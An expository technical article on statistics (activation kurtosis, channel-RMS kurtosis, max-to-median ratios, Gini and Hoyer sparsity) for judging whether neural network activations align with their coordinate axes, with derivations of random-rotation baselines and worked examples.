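# Measuring how far neural representations align with their coordinate axes: activation kurtosis and related statistics

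## Activation vectors, axes and rotations

Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, to the next layer. In a language model, a layer produces one activation vector for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Activation kurtosis and related statistics give evidence about whether a single position in the vector, such as the seventeenth number, means anything in particular or whether the positions are just an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

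Much research depends on whether the coordinates are arbitrary. One tradition studies coordinates one at a time and has found some that respond to punctuation, grammatical number or the sentiment of a text. Another looks for directions that span many coordinates, as in the word-vector arithmetic where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out that if the coordinates are arbitrary, the first tradition recovers nothing that a random direction would not also give. If they are not arbitrary, any method that ignores them misses real structure. De Varda and colleagues tested 12 language models and concluded that their coordinates are partly arbitrary.

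### Features along one axis or across many

Take a layer that is four numbers wide, and suppose some input produces the activation vector (0, 6, 0, 0). Each of the four positions is an axis; "unit" and "neuron" are other names for the same thing. Researchers usually think of a feature, meaning some property of the input such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the four-dimensional space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation vector as a sum

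$$x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots$$

where $w_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly the feature is present.

Suppose the French feature is present with strength 6. If its direction is (0, 1, 0, 0), the vector is (0, 6, 0, 0), and an observer can detect the feature by looking at the second neuron alone. If its direction is instead (½, ½, ½, ½), the vector is (3, 3, 3, 3), which has the same length, and the next layer can still recover the 6 by taking a dot product with the direction. But the feature is now spread equally across four neurons, and each neuron's activation also includes contributions from any other active features whose directions have a nonzero component on that neuron.

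Wider layers dilute a feature much further. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) note in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that a feature pointing in a random direction contributes about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its magnitude to each of $d$ coordinates. Their model had 1,280 coordinates, so a feature of strength 6 would typically add or subtract about 0.17 at each one, too little to notice by looking at individual neurons.

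### What a rotation changes

Now take a layer with only two neurons and two inputs, with activation vectors $a = (4, 0)$ and $b = (0, 3)$. The distance between them is 5. Rotate the plane by 45 degrees, which means multiplying each vector by

$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The vectors become roughly (2.83, 2.83) and (−2.12, 2.12). Their lengths are still 4 and 3, the angle between them is still a right angle, and the distance between them is still 5. But each input now gives both neurons activations of equal magnitude, whereas before the rotation it activated only one.

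The same holds in any number of dimensions for an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which satisfies $Q^\top Q = I$. (Orthogonal matrices include reflections as well as rotations, but the difference does not matter here.) The squared length of $Qx$ is $x^\top Q^\top Q x = x^\top x$, so $Q$ preserves all lengths, and therefore all distances and angles between vectors. A measure based only on these distances or angles cannot detect whether the axes are special. To detect special axes, a statistic must change when the data are rotated, and the natural control is to recompute it on a randomly rotated copy of the data.

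### Where the architecture singles out the axes

The architecture of some layers distinguishes their axes from other directions. The standard example is the hidden layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The function is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

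Rotating activations before ReLU and rotating them back afterwards can change the result. ReLU leaves $b = (0, 3)$ unchanged, but it turns the rotated copy (−2.12, 2.12) into (0, 2.12), and rotating that back by 45 degrees gives (1.5, 1.5) instead of (0, 3). *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) identifies which linear maps can be applied before an elementwise function and undone by a linear map afterwards without changing the result. Reordering the neurons always meets this condition. For ReLU, the only maps that meet it are reorderings combined with a positive rescaling of each axis, which excludes general rotations; the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) gives the same list.

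In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn this into a theorem about pairs of networks. ReLU creates a kink, a sudden change of slope, wherever a coordinate crosses zero, and an invertible linear map cannot remove it. If such maps relate the two networks' activations both before and after the nonlinearity, then every axis that the task uses in one network must match a single axis in the other, up to scale. The theorem is limited to axes the task uses because a neuron that never crosses zero on the data, or that has no outgoing weight, leaves no detectable kink.

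The residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is a running vector for each token. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector looked up in a table, and every attention block and MLP block reads from it and adds its output back in. Its coordinates are called channels. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, observed that the blocks read and write only through full matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream without changing what the model does.

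The argument takes only a few lines. Leave normalization aside for a moment and write a block as

$$h \;\to\; h + W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}} h),$$

where $h$ is the residual stream and $f$ is whatever nonlinear work the block does. Pick any orthogonal $Q$. Replace the embedding matrix $E$ by $QE$, so that the stream starts out as $Qh$. Replace every reading matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and every writing matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ by $QW_{\text{out}}$. The block now computes $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q h = W_{\text{in}}h$, so $f$ receives exactly the numbers it received before. The block then adds $QW_{\text{out}}f(W_{\text{in}}h)$, and the stream is again $Q$ times what it would have been. At the end the output matrix, which is one more reader, undoes the rotation. The two models give identical predictions and share no channel values.

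Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this for transformers with the normalization described below, and used it to shrink models by rotating the stream and then deleting the least important coordinates. *ARO* (2026) points out that the same $Q$ has to be applied throughout the embedding, every layer and the output matrix, because all blocks add into one shared sum. Rotating the activations without changing the weights to match alters the function. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah applied the full rotation to a trained model whose normalization they had simplified. The baseline loss was about 3.02 nats, and the rotation changed it only slightly, by less than it varies between random seeds.

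All these rotated models have the same loss, so minimizing the loss does not favor any one of them. In theory, we should therefore expect residual channels to be arbitrary. The same argument applies to the queries and keys inside an attention head, the vectors whose dot products determine which tokens attend to which. Multiplying all queries and keys by the same rotation leaves every dot product unchanged.

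### Privileged is not the same as axis-aligned

A privileged basis is one that the architecture or the training process treats differently from other bases. The hidden layer of an MLP has one, and the residual stream, by the argument above, should not. Features are axis-aligned when their directions lie along the axes, or unusually close to them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues warn that a privileged basis does not imply axis-aligned features. It only makes it sensible to ask whether features line up with neurons, and they found that features often do not. One explanation they offer is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions cannot all lie along the axes and single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

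An axis can look unusual without being meaningful. Suppose one channel has the value 50 on every token while all the others stay near 1. Any statistic discussed here will correctly flag that channel, because no random rotation of ordinary data would produce it. But since its value is the same for every token, it carries no information about which token is present.

### Normalization

The derivation for the residual stream left out one step. Before a block reads the stream, most transformers normalize it, and the older of the two common methods does depend on the axes. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, set the two side by side. LayerNorm computes

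$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma} + b_i, \qquad \mu = \frac1d\sum_j x_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2},$$

with a learned gain $\gamma_i$ and a learned offset $b_i$ for each coordinate. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich proposed mainly to save computing time, drops the mean:

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

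Dividing by the RMS commutes with rotation, because the RMS is the length of the vector over $\sqrt d$ and rotation preserves length. Subtracting the mean generally does not, because it removes the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1), a direction defined by the axes. In the two-neuron example, centering turns (4, 0) into (2, −2) but turns the rotated copy (2.83, 2.83) into (0, 0). Centering commutes only with rotations that map the all-ones vector to itself or to its negative, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes. The gains also depend on the axes, since each one stretches its own coordinate by its own factor. The offset is a fixed vector and can rotate along with everything else.

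In a numerical check, *KroQuant* (2026) rotates the input at random, normalizes it, rotates it back, and compares the result with plain normalization. For RMSNorm without gains, the largest discrepancy was 0.0000017, which is rounding error; for LayerNorm, it was 0.92.

The channels of a finished model are still arbitrary, because the normalization layers' gains and mean subtraction are linear and can be folded into neighboring matrices. The gains multiply into the next matrix that reads from the stream, and the mean subtraction multiplies into the embedding and the matrices that write to the stream. Ashkboos and colleagues convert LayerNorm models to RMSNorm form this way without changing the output, and can then rotate the residual stream freely. During training, however, the gains are separate parameters, one per channel, so *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists them as an exception to the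 rule that the residual stream has no privileged basis.

### How the optimizer updates the weights

The optimizer is another place where axes can enter, and it is easy to overlook because it leaves no trace in the formula for the finished network. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight $\theta_i$ against its gradient $g_i$, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, g_i.$$

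Adam, which comes from the paper *Adam* (2014) and remains very widely used, does this instead:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\hat m_i$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $\hat v_i$ is a running average of its squared gradient (the hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero), and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam performs the division separately for every weight. Suppose two weights have gradients 3 and 1 on the first step. SGD moves the first weight three times as far as the second, but Adam divides 3 by 3 and 1 by 1, and so moves both by the same amount. Adam's update therefore depends on the coordinates used to describe the weights, so Adam, unlike SGD, would follow a different path through a rotated copy of the same problem. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found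 that residual channels were not arbitrary in practice, and provisionally attributed this to Adam's division.

### Quantization

Axes also matter for quantization, which stores a network's weights or activations in few bits to save memory and time. *DartQuant* (2025) describes a scheme that keeps both as 4-bit integers. A simple version allows the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and picks one step size for a group of values, so that the largest just fits. The values 0.3, −0.5, 0.7 and 0.1 fit well with a step of 0.1, as 3, −5, 7 and 1. If a fifth value of 70 joins the group, the step has to grow to 10, and the first four all round to zero. One channel with huge values can likewise make small values round to zero in every channel that shares its step size. A suitable rotation reduces the problem by spreading large values across channels. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, it can turn a lone 70 into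 values of about 1.1 in magnitude at every position. *QuaRot* (2024) and *ConQuR* (2026) both build on this idea. A rotation of the residual stream folds into the weights beforehand, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

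## The statistics and the values they take when no axis is special

Let $X$ be the $n \times d$ table whose rows are the activation vectors of $n$ tokens at some layer of a network, so $X_{t,j}$ is the value of axis $j$ on token $t$. The statistics in this literature differ mainly in whether they are computed along a row, down a column, or over the whole table. Several are called "kurtosis", although the choice of row, column or whole table changes both what the statistic detects and what value to expect from arbitrary axes.

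### Kurtosis along a row

Per-token kurtosis takes one row $x$, divides its fourth moment by its squared second moment, and then averages the result over tokens:

$$K(x) = \frac{\frac1d\sum_j x_j^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j x_j^2\right)^2}.$$

Elhage and colleagues used this version on the residual stream. Fourth powers give large coordinates far more weight than small ones, so the ratio grows as the vector concentrates on fewer axes. The four-neuron vector (0, 6, 0, 0) has a fourth moment of 1296/4 = 324 and a second moment of 36/4 = 9, so its kurtosis is 324/81 = 4. The vector (3, 3, 3, 3) has a kurtosis of 1. The statistic always lies between 1 and $d$, so these are the two extremes for $d = 4$. Doubling every coordinate leaves the kurtosis unchanged.

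*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a centred version, which subtracts the average coordinate of the vector before taking the moments. The two versions agree if the coordinates already average close to zero, but can differ greatly otherwise. For example, centring turns (3, 3, 3, 3) into the zero vector. Centring also depends slightly on the axes, like the mean subtraction in LayerNorm. A third convention, excess kurtosis, subtracts 3 from the result so that a Gaussian has a value of 0.

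Dividing $d$ by the uncentred kurtosis gives an effective number of coordinates in use. To see why, scale $x$ to length 1. Then $\sum_j x_j^2 = 1$, the kurtosis becomes $d\sum_j x_j^4$, and

$$\frac{d}{K(x)} = \frac{1}{\sum_j x_j^4}.$$

If $k$ coordinates have equal magnitude and the rest are zero, each nonzero squared coordinate is $1/k$, the sum of fourth powers is $1/k$, and the formula gives $k$. Physicists call the result of this formula the participation ratio. A kurtosis of 50 in a layer 1,000 numbers wide therefore means the vector is as concentrated as one with 20 equal nonzero coordinates. *From pink to brown* (2026), a paper on a quantum model, uses the participation ratio to measure how widely a state spreads over a given basis. *Random matrix analysis of localization properties of Gene co-expression network* (2010) uses the inverse, $\sum_j x_j^4$, to find how many components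 contribute significantly to an eigenvector.

A kurtosis well above 3 is evidence of special axes, but a kurtosis of 3 does not show that the axes are arbitrary. The effective count gives one counterexample, a vector with equal magnitude on exactly one third of its axes and zeros on the others. Its kurtosis is 3, about the same as a random direction's, even though no random rotation would produce all those zeros. Elhage and colleagues point out that features with Gaussian strengths would also score 3, even if they lay along the axes.

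Since the ceiling is $d$, raw values from models of different widths are hard to compare. Kaul and colleagues work out the centred kurtosis of a vector made of standard Gaussian noise plus a single outlier of size $d$, and get

$$d - 4 + \frac{12}{d} - \frac{6}{d^2}.$$

Doubling the width then roughly doubles the kurtosis, although both vectors consist almost entirely of one coordinate. In their own models, the largest activation was 1,856 at width 512 and 56,798 at width 2,048, so an outlier as large as $d$ is plausible. Dividing the kurtosis by $d$ puts such models of different widths on a common scale.

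### Kurtosis down the columns

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, first summarize each channel by its root-mean-square size over all tokens,

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_t X_{t,j}^2},$$

and then take the kurtosis of these $d$ sizes:

$$K_{\text{RMS}} = \frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

This is the kurtosis of channel RMS. It equals 1 when all channels are the same size and approaches $d$ when one channel is much larger than the rest. Because it averages over tokens first, the statistic doesn't reflect how a channel's activity is spread across them. A channel that equals 5 on every token and one that is zero on 99% of tokens and 50 on the others have the same RMS, so they count equally.

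Within-axis kurtosis picks up what this one leaves out. It takes a single column and asks how unevenly its activity is spread over tokens:

$$k_j = \frac{\frac1n\sum_t X_{t,j}^4}{s_j^4}.$$

The channel that is always 5 has a within-axis kurtosis of 1. The one that fires on 1% of tokens, always at the same strength, has a kurtosis of 100, by the same counting argument as before, applied to tokens. A channel with Gaussian values has a kurtosis of 3. Multiplying a channel by a constant doesn't change its within-axis kurtosis, so this statistic doesn't measure how large the channel is compared with its neighbors.

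Neither formula subtracts a channel's mean. Doing so would reduce a channel that has the same value on every token to zero. He and colleagues found that centring made no qualitative difference to their results, which suggests that the large channels in their models were not simply constant across tokens.

### Ratios built on the largest coordinate

He and colleagues also use a max-median ratio, abbreviated MMR. For each token it divides the largest absolute coordinate by the median absolute coordinate:

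$$\text{MMR}(x) = \frac{\max_j |x_j|}{\operatorname{median}_j |x_j|}.$$

They usually average the result over tokens, though they note that the median or maximum would also work. The smallest possible value is 1, and there is no upper limit.

The abbreviation MMR is used for two different ratios. In *Beyond Outliers*, a study of how the choice of optimizer affects quantization, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) expand it as "max-to-mean ratio" in the abstract and "max-to-median ratio" in the body. The max-to-mean ratio cannot exceed $d$, because the mean absolute coordinate is at least $1/d$ of the largest one, but the max-to-median ratio is infinite whenever more than half the coordinates are zero, which happens easily after ReLU. A reader who sees "MMR" without a formula should check which denominator the code uses.

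The max-to-median and max-to-mean ratios also have different baselines. For $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, the median absolute value is about 0.67 and the mean absolute value about 0.80. Kaul and colleagues take the largest absolute value to be about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$, which is 3.8 at $d = 1280$. That formula holds for very large $d$ and is slightly too high at this width, where the average maximum is closer to 3.5. A randomly oriented vector with 1,280 coordinates therefore has a max-to-median ratio of about 5.2 and a max-to-mean ratio of about 4.4. Both baselines rise slowly with width, and the max-to-median baseline reaches about 5.6 at $d = 4096$.

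A further option, from Kaul and colleagues, divides the largest absolute coordinate by the length of the vector. This ratio, call it $m$, runs from $1/\sqrt d$ when all coordinates are equal in magnitude to 1 when only one is nonzero. For a random direction in 1,280 dimensions it is about 0.1. It is close to being kurtosis in another form. For a vector of length 1, the sum of fourth powers is at least $m^4$, the contribution of the largest coordinate alone, and at most $m^2$, because no squared coordinate exceeds $m^2$ and the squares add up to 1. Hence

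$$d\,m^4 \;\le\; K(x) \;\le\; d\,m^2.$$

When $m$ is near 1, the two bounds meet and kurtosis adds no information. Kaul and colleagues found correlations of 0.85 to 0.99 between the two statistics across the layers of six public GPT-2 and Llama models. The max-based ratios are easier to connect to quantization, where the largest value sets the step size. But they depend on a single coordinate, so 50 moderately large channels can raise kurtosis while leaving these ratios almost unchanged.

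### How sparse a single axis is

If an axis stands for one property of the input, and most inputs lack that property, the axis should be silent most of the time. The simplest measure is the fraction of inputs on which it is active:

$$\frac1n\,\#\{t : |X_{t,j}| > \epsilon\}.$$

After ReLU, a threshold of $\epsilon = 0$ works because inactive neurons output exact zeros. In the residual stream almost nothing is exactly zero, so the result depends on $\epsilon$. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) object to counting exact zeros because it treats an infinitesimal value like a large one, and to using a threshold because the result is only as meaningful as the choice of $\epsilon$.

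Two alternatives need no threshold. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the absolute values of one axis over $n$ inputs. The Hoyer measure compares their sum with their length as a vector:

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt n - \sum_t c_t \big/ \sqrt{\sum_t c_t^2}}{\sqrt n - 1}.$$

The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, sorts the values from smallest, $c_{(1)}$, to largest, $c_{(n)}$, and computes

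$$\text{Gini} = 1 - 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{c_{(i)}}{\sum_t c_t}\cdot\frac{n - i + \frac12}{n}.$$

Hoyer sparsity and the Gini coefficient are both 0 when all values are equal. When only one of $n$ inputs gives a nonzero value, Hoyer is 1 and Gini is $1 - 1/n$. The baselines for an axis with Gaussian values are about 0.20 for Hoyer and 0.41 for Gini. If an axis is active on 10% of inputs and its values are Gaussian when active, Hoyer is about 0.75 and Gini about 0.94.

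Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen sparsity measures against six requirements, most of them borrowed from the study of inequality:

- *Robin Hood*: moving some amount from a larger value to a smaller one lowers sparsity.
- *Scaling*: multiplying everything by a constant changes nothing.
- *Rising Tide*: adding the same amount to every value lowers sparsity.
- *Cloning*: duplicating the whole list changes nothing.
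- *Bill Gates*: making one value ever larger raises sparsity.
- *Babies*: adding zeros raises sparsity.

Only Gini met all six criteria. Hoyer failed Cloning, though only narrowly for long lists. Their version of kurtosis, $\sum_t c_t^4 / (\sum_t c_t^2)^2$, met only Scaling, Rising Tide and Bill Gates. That version omits the factor $n$ in the definitions above. With the factor included, kurtosis also meets Cloning and Babies, because duplicating the list leaves it unchanged and adding a zero raises it.

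Kurtosis still fails the Robin Hood criterion, which limits what it can detect. Hurley and Rickard's counterexample moves 0.01 from the middle value of (0.3, 1, 2) to the smallest, giving (0.31, 0.99, 2). The values are now more equal, yet the kurtosis rises from 1.969 to 1.976. The largest value, which dominates the fourth moment, has not changed, while the second moment in the denominator has shrunk. Kurtosis therefore mostly reflects the largest values and can move in the wrong direction when the smaller ones change.

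Kurtosis also rises slowly until an axis is very sparse. Suppose an axis is 0 on a fraction $p$ of inputs and 1 on the rest. Its kurtosis is $1/(1-p)$, which is 2 at $p = 0.5$, 10 at $p = 0.9$, and 100 at $p = 0.99$. Hurley and Rickard saw the same curve in simulation, nearly flat at first and then rising steeply close to the sparsest case. A few extremely sparse axes can therefore account for most of the average kurtosis over many axes.

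### What a random direction scores

If the axes are arbitrary, an activation vector should look like a vector pointing in a random direction. The expected kurtosis of such a vector has an exact value, and *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (2026) derives the moments needed to calculate it using only symmetry.

Let $x$ be a random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. All coordinates are statistically alike, so write $M = \mathbb E[x_1^4]$ and $V = \mathbb E[x_1^2x_2^2]$. Squaring the identity $\sum_j x_j^2 = 1$ and taking the average gives

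$$dM + d(d-1)V = 1.$$

A second equation comes from rotating the first two coordinates by 45 degrees, which replaces $x_1$ and $x_2$ by $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$. A random direction is still a random direction after a rotation, so $V$ must stay the same:

$$V = \mathbb E\left[\tfrac14 (x_1+x_2)^2(x_1-x_2)^2\right] = \tfrac14\,\mathbb E\left[(x_1^2 - x_2^2)^2\right] = \tfrac12(M - V).$$

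Hence $M = 3V$. Substituting into the first equation gives $V = 1/(d(d+2))$ and $M = 3/(d(d+2))$. The kurtosis of a vector of length 1 is $d\sum_j x_j^4$, so its average is $d \cdot d \cdot M$, or

$$\mathbb E[K] = \frac{3d}{d+2}.$$

This is 1.5 in two dimensions, 2 in four, and 2.995 at $d = 1280$, approaching the familiar value of 3 as layers get wider. By the effective count, a random direction uses about a third of its coordinates. *From pink to brown* gives a count of $(d+2)/3$ for its random states.

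A single vector will not hit the average exactly. To estimate the spread, replace the random direction by $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers $g_j$. This is legitimate because a Gaussian vector points in a random direction and kurtosis ignores length. For large $d$, small fluctuations in the two moments combine to

$$K \approx 3 + \frac1d\sum_j \left(g_j^4 - 6g_j^2 + 3\right).$$

Each term of the sum has mean 0 and variance 24, so the standard deviation of $K$ is about $\sqrt{24/d}$. For 1,280 channels that is 0.14.

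Averaging over a million tokens may not remove this error, because a rotated baseline applies the same rotation to every token, which makes their errors correlated. If two vectors have cosine similarity $\rho$, the covariance of their kurtoses under a random rotation is about $24\rho^4/d$. With many tokens whose pairwise similarity is 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.001, and one rotation is enough. With a pairwise similarity of 0.9, which a large component shared by all tokens can produce, the standard deviation is 0.11, and more tokens will not reduce it. Repeating the calculation with several independent rotations shows which case applies.

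### What channel sizes score after a random rotation

The kurtosis of channel RMS needs a different baseline, and neither 1 nor 3 is right in general. He and colleagues point out that the squared channel sizes are the diagonal entries of a matrix, $A = X^\top X/n$, which records the average product of every pair of channels. In those terms,

$$K_{\text{RMS}} = \frac{\frac1d\sum_j A_{jj}^2}{\left(\frac1d \operatorname{tr}A\right)^2},$$

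where $\operatorname{tr}A$, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. A random rotation leaves the trace alone but replaces each diagonal entry by $u^\top A u$, where $u$ is a random vector of length 1. The baseline therefore depends on the average of $(u^\top A u)^2$.

To find it, describe $u$ in the coordinate system in which $A$ is diagonal, with entries $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$. In that system $u$ is still a random direction, and $u^\top A u = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i^2$. Squaring and inserting the values of $M$ and $V$ from above gives

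$$\mathbb E\left[(u^\top A u)^2\right] = M\sum_i\lambda_i^2 + V\sum_{i\neq j}\lambda_i\lambda_j = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}A)^2 + 2\operatorname{tr}(A^2)}{d(d+2)}.$$

*The Spectral Distribution of Matrix Least Squares Solutions* (2026) proves a version with two different matrices, and *Statistical inference on kurtosis of elliptical distributions* (2024) lists that version along with formulas for higher moments. Substituting the average into $K_{\text{RMS}}$ yields

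$$\mathbb E[K_{\text{RMS}}] = \frac{d}{d+2}\left(1 + \frac{2}{\text{PR}}\right), \qquad \text{PR} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}A)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(A^2)}.$$

Like $d/K$, PR is a participation ratio, but it counts directions of any kind instead of axes, so rotating the data does not change it. If the activations spread evenly over all $d$ dimensions, PR equals $d$ and the baseline is exactly 1. If all activation vectors lie along one line, PR equals 1 and the baseline is $3d/(d+2)$, the same as for a single vector. Every other case falls in between. Because $A$ includes the mean of the activations, a large component common to all tokens lowers PR and raises the baseline.

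He and colleagues rightly describe 1 as the value at which no channel is larger than any other, but arbitrary axes can give a higher value. In a wide layer whose activations have a PR of 2, random rotations give an average of about 2, so a measured value of 2 there is not evidence of special axes.

### Two ways to get a high kurtosis

Some authors compute one kurtosis over the whole table, pooling all tokens and axes. This pooled kurtosis splits exactly into the two column statistics. By the definition of within-axis kurtosis, the fourth moment of column $j$ is $k_j s_j^4$, so

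$$K_{\text{pool}} = \frac{\frac1d\sum_j k_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

Multiplying and dividing by $\sum_j s_j^4$ gives

$$K_{\text{pool}} = K_{\text{RMS}} \times \frac{\sum_j s_j^4\,k_j}{\sum_j s_j^4}.$$

The first factor measures how unequal the channels are in size. The second is an average of the within-axis kurtoses, weighted by $s_j^4$, so large channels dominate. This factorization requires no assumptions about the data. A high pooled value can come from either factor, and the two have very different implications for whether the axes are meaningful.

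An example of the first kind of case is 1,000 channels of independent standard Gaussian noise with a constant added to one of them, which Kaul and colleagues use as a simplified model of a transformer's residual stream. With a constant of 10, the pooled kurtosis is 11.2, the product of a factor of 9.26 from the channels' unequal sizes and a factor of 1.21 from within the axes. With a constant of 30, it is 226.7, and the factors are 225.2 and 1.007. Nearly all of this kurtosis comes from the constant, which carries no information. The axes are still clearly special, since the kurtosis of channel RMS in the second example is 225.2 and its random-rotation baseline is about 1.4.

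Now take 1,000 channels of equal size, each active on a random 10% of tokens, with Gaussian strength when active. The within-axis kurtosis of each channel is $0.1\cdot 3/0.1^2 = 30$. Because the channels are the same size, the pooled kurtosis is also 30 and the kurtosis of channel RMS is 1. Every axis here behaves as a separate sparse feature, as an interpretability researcher would hope. The kurtosis of channel RMS does not detect this alignment, even by comparison with rotated data, because its random-rotation baseline is also 1.

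The table sets these two cases beside plain Gaussian noise, all with 1,000 channels and many tokens.

| Statistic | Gaussian noise | One channel offset by 30 | Every channel active on 10% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled kurtosis | 3 | 227 | 30 |
| Kurtosis of channel RMS | 1 | 225 | 1 |
| Weighted within-axis kurtosis | 3 | 1.01 | 30 |
| Max-to-median ratio | 5.1 | 44 | infinite |
| Largest coordinate / vector length | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
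| Gini index of a typical axis | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.94 |

Pooled kurtosis is more than seven times as high for the layer with an uninformative constant offset in one channel as for the layer full of sparse features. The sparsity measures rank the two layers in the opposite order. The offset channel has a Gini index of about 0.02, which makes it the least sparse axis in its layer.

Per-token kurtosis does not separate the cases either. It is close to the pooled value in both, because the tokens within each example have similar lengths, and a random rotation brings it down to about 3 in both. Kaul and colleagues instead consider a rotation that spreads the constant evenly over all channels, so each coordinate becomes 0.95 plus Gaussian noise. The centred kurtosis is then 3, as they say, but the uncentred kurtosis is about 2.6. A value clearly below the baseline is therefore also a sign of a special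 basis, here one that spreads the data more evenly than a random one would.

### Tokens of very different lengths

The product identity works equally well with rows and columns exchanged. If $r_t$ is the root-mean-square size of token $t$ and $K_t$ its per-token kurtosis, then

$$K_{\text{pool}} = \frac{\frac1n\sum_t r_t^4}{\left(\frac1n\sum_t r_t^2\right)^2} \times \frac{\sum_t r_t^4\,K_t}{\sum_t r_t^4}.$$

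The first factor depends only on the lengths of the vectors, which rotation does not change. If these lengths vary a lot across tokens, pooled kurtosis is high whether or not the axes are special.

Suppose that every token's vector is Gaussian noise, but 1 token in 1,000 has 100 times the usual length. Taking the usual $r_t$ as 1, the average of $r_t^4$ is about 100,001 and the average of $r_t^2$ is about 11.0, so the first factor is about 827. Each token still has a per-token kurtosis of 3, so the pooled kurtosis is about 2,480 in the native basis and every other. A researcher who compared this number with 3 would wrongly conclude that the data have strongly privileged axes. Comparing it with the kurtosis of a rotated copy of the data would avoid the mistake, and so would using per-token kurtosis, which divides out each token's length before averaging.

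Rare long tokens can distort the column statistics too. In this example they carry 91% of the total squared activation. If they all share the same vector, as they might if each is the first token of a text, the PR of the table falls to about 1.2. The random-rotation baseline for the kurtosis of channel RMS then rises from 1 to about 2.65. The measured value will also mostly describe those rare tokens, which make up only 0.1% of all tokens.

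Activation vectors do differ in length in this way. *Mahalanobis++* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, found that the lengths of image classifiers' activation vectors vary much more than a Gaussian model predicts, and that rescaling every vector to the same length makes the distribution less heavy-tailed. In language models, the first token is usually the one that differs. Kaul and colleagues report it separately, partly for this reason. In their largest model trained with standard methods, the kurtosis averaged 1,657 at the first position and 352 elsewhere. These values were computed per token, so they reflect differences in concentration, not length. But the largest activation was also eight times as large at the first position, and pooling the tokens would have mixed differences in concentration with differences in length.

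The location of the measurement in the network matters for the same reason. RMSNorm without gains rescales every token's activation vector to the same length. This leaves per-token kurtosis and MMR unchanged, as He and colleagues note for MMR, but it can change pooled kurtosis, within-axis kurtosis and the kurtosis of channel RMS. Two papers may therefore not be measuring the same thing if one applies a formula before normalization and the other applies it after.

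### Layers that pass through ReLU

A rotated baseline can still mislead in the hidden layer of an MLP, because the nonlinear function gives the axes a distinctive distribution before any training. In a wide layer with random weights, the values that enter ReLU are close to Gaussian, and ReLU sets about half of them to zero. If the inputs have unit variance, the outputs, including the zeros, have a second moment of 0.5 and a fourth moment of 1.5. Their uncentred kurtosis is therefore $1.5/0.5^2 = 6$. Subtracting the mean of about 0.40 first gives a centred kurtosis of 5.4.

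Randomly rotating these activations brings the kurtosis back to about 3, so the comparison correctly shows that the axes are special. The architecture makes them special by applying ReLU along them, even though the network has learned nothing. Sparsity measures have the same problem because each neuron outputs exactly zero on about half of random inputs, while projections onto most random directions in the same space are never exactly zero.

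The same network with its initial random weights, run on the same inputs, controls for this effect. The ReLU function alone produces a centred kurtosis of 5.4, so only a departure from the untrained value can count as evidence of something learned in a trained ReLU layer. An untrained model's residual stream should instead have a kurtosis close to 3, because random output matrices mix the MLP's neurons before their values reach the stream.

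## 2013 to 2022: neurons against random directions, and the first outlier channels

Statisticians were searching for informative directions in data long before anyone asked whether a neural network's axes were among them. Projection pursuit, a method from the 1970s, projects high-dimensional data onto one direction at a time and looks for interesting distributions, which usually means ones far from Gaussian. Diaconis and Freedman (1984) justified this approach in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* by proving that most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian under suitable conditions. Roughly, the data points must have similar lengths, and most pairs must be nearly orthogonal. A random direction then gives an approximately Gaussian distribution almost regardless of the structure in the data, so a direction that gives a different distribution is worth examining.

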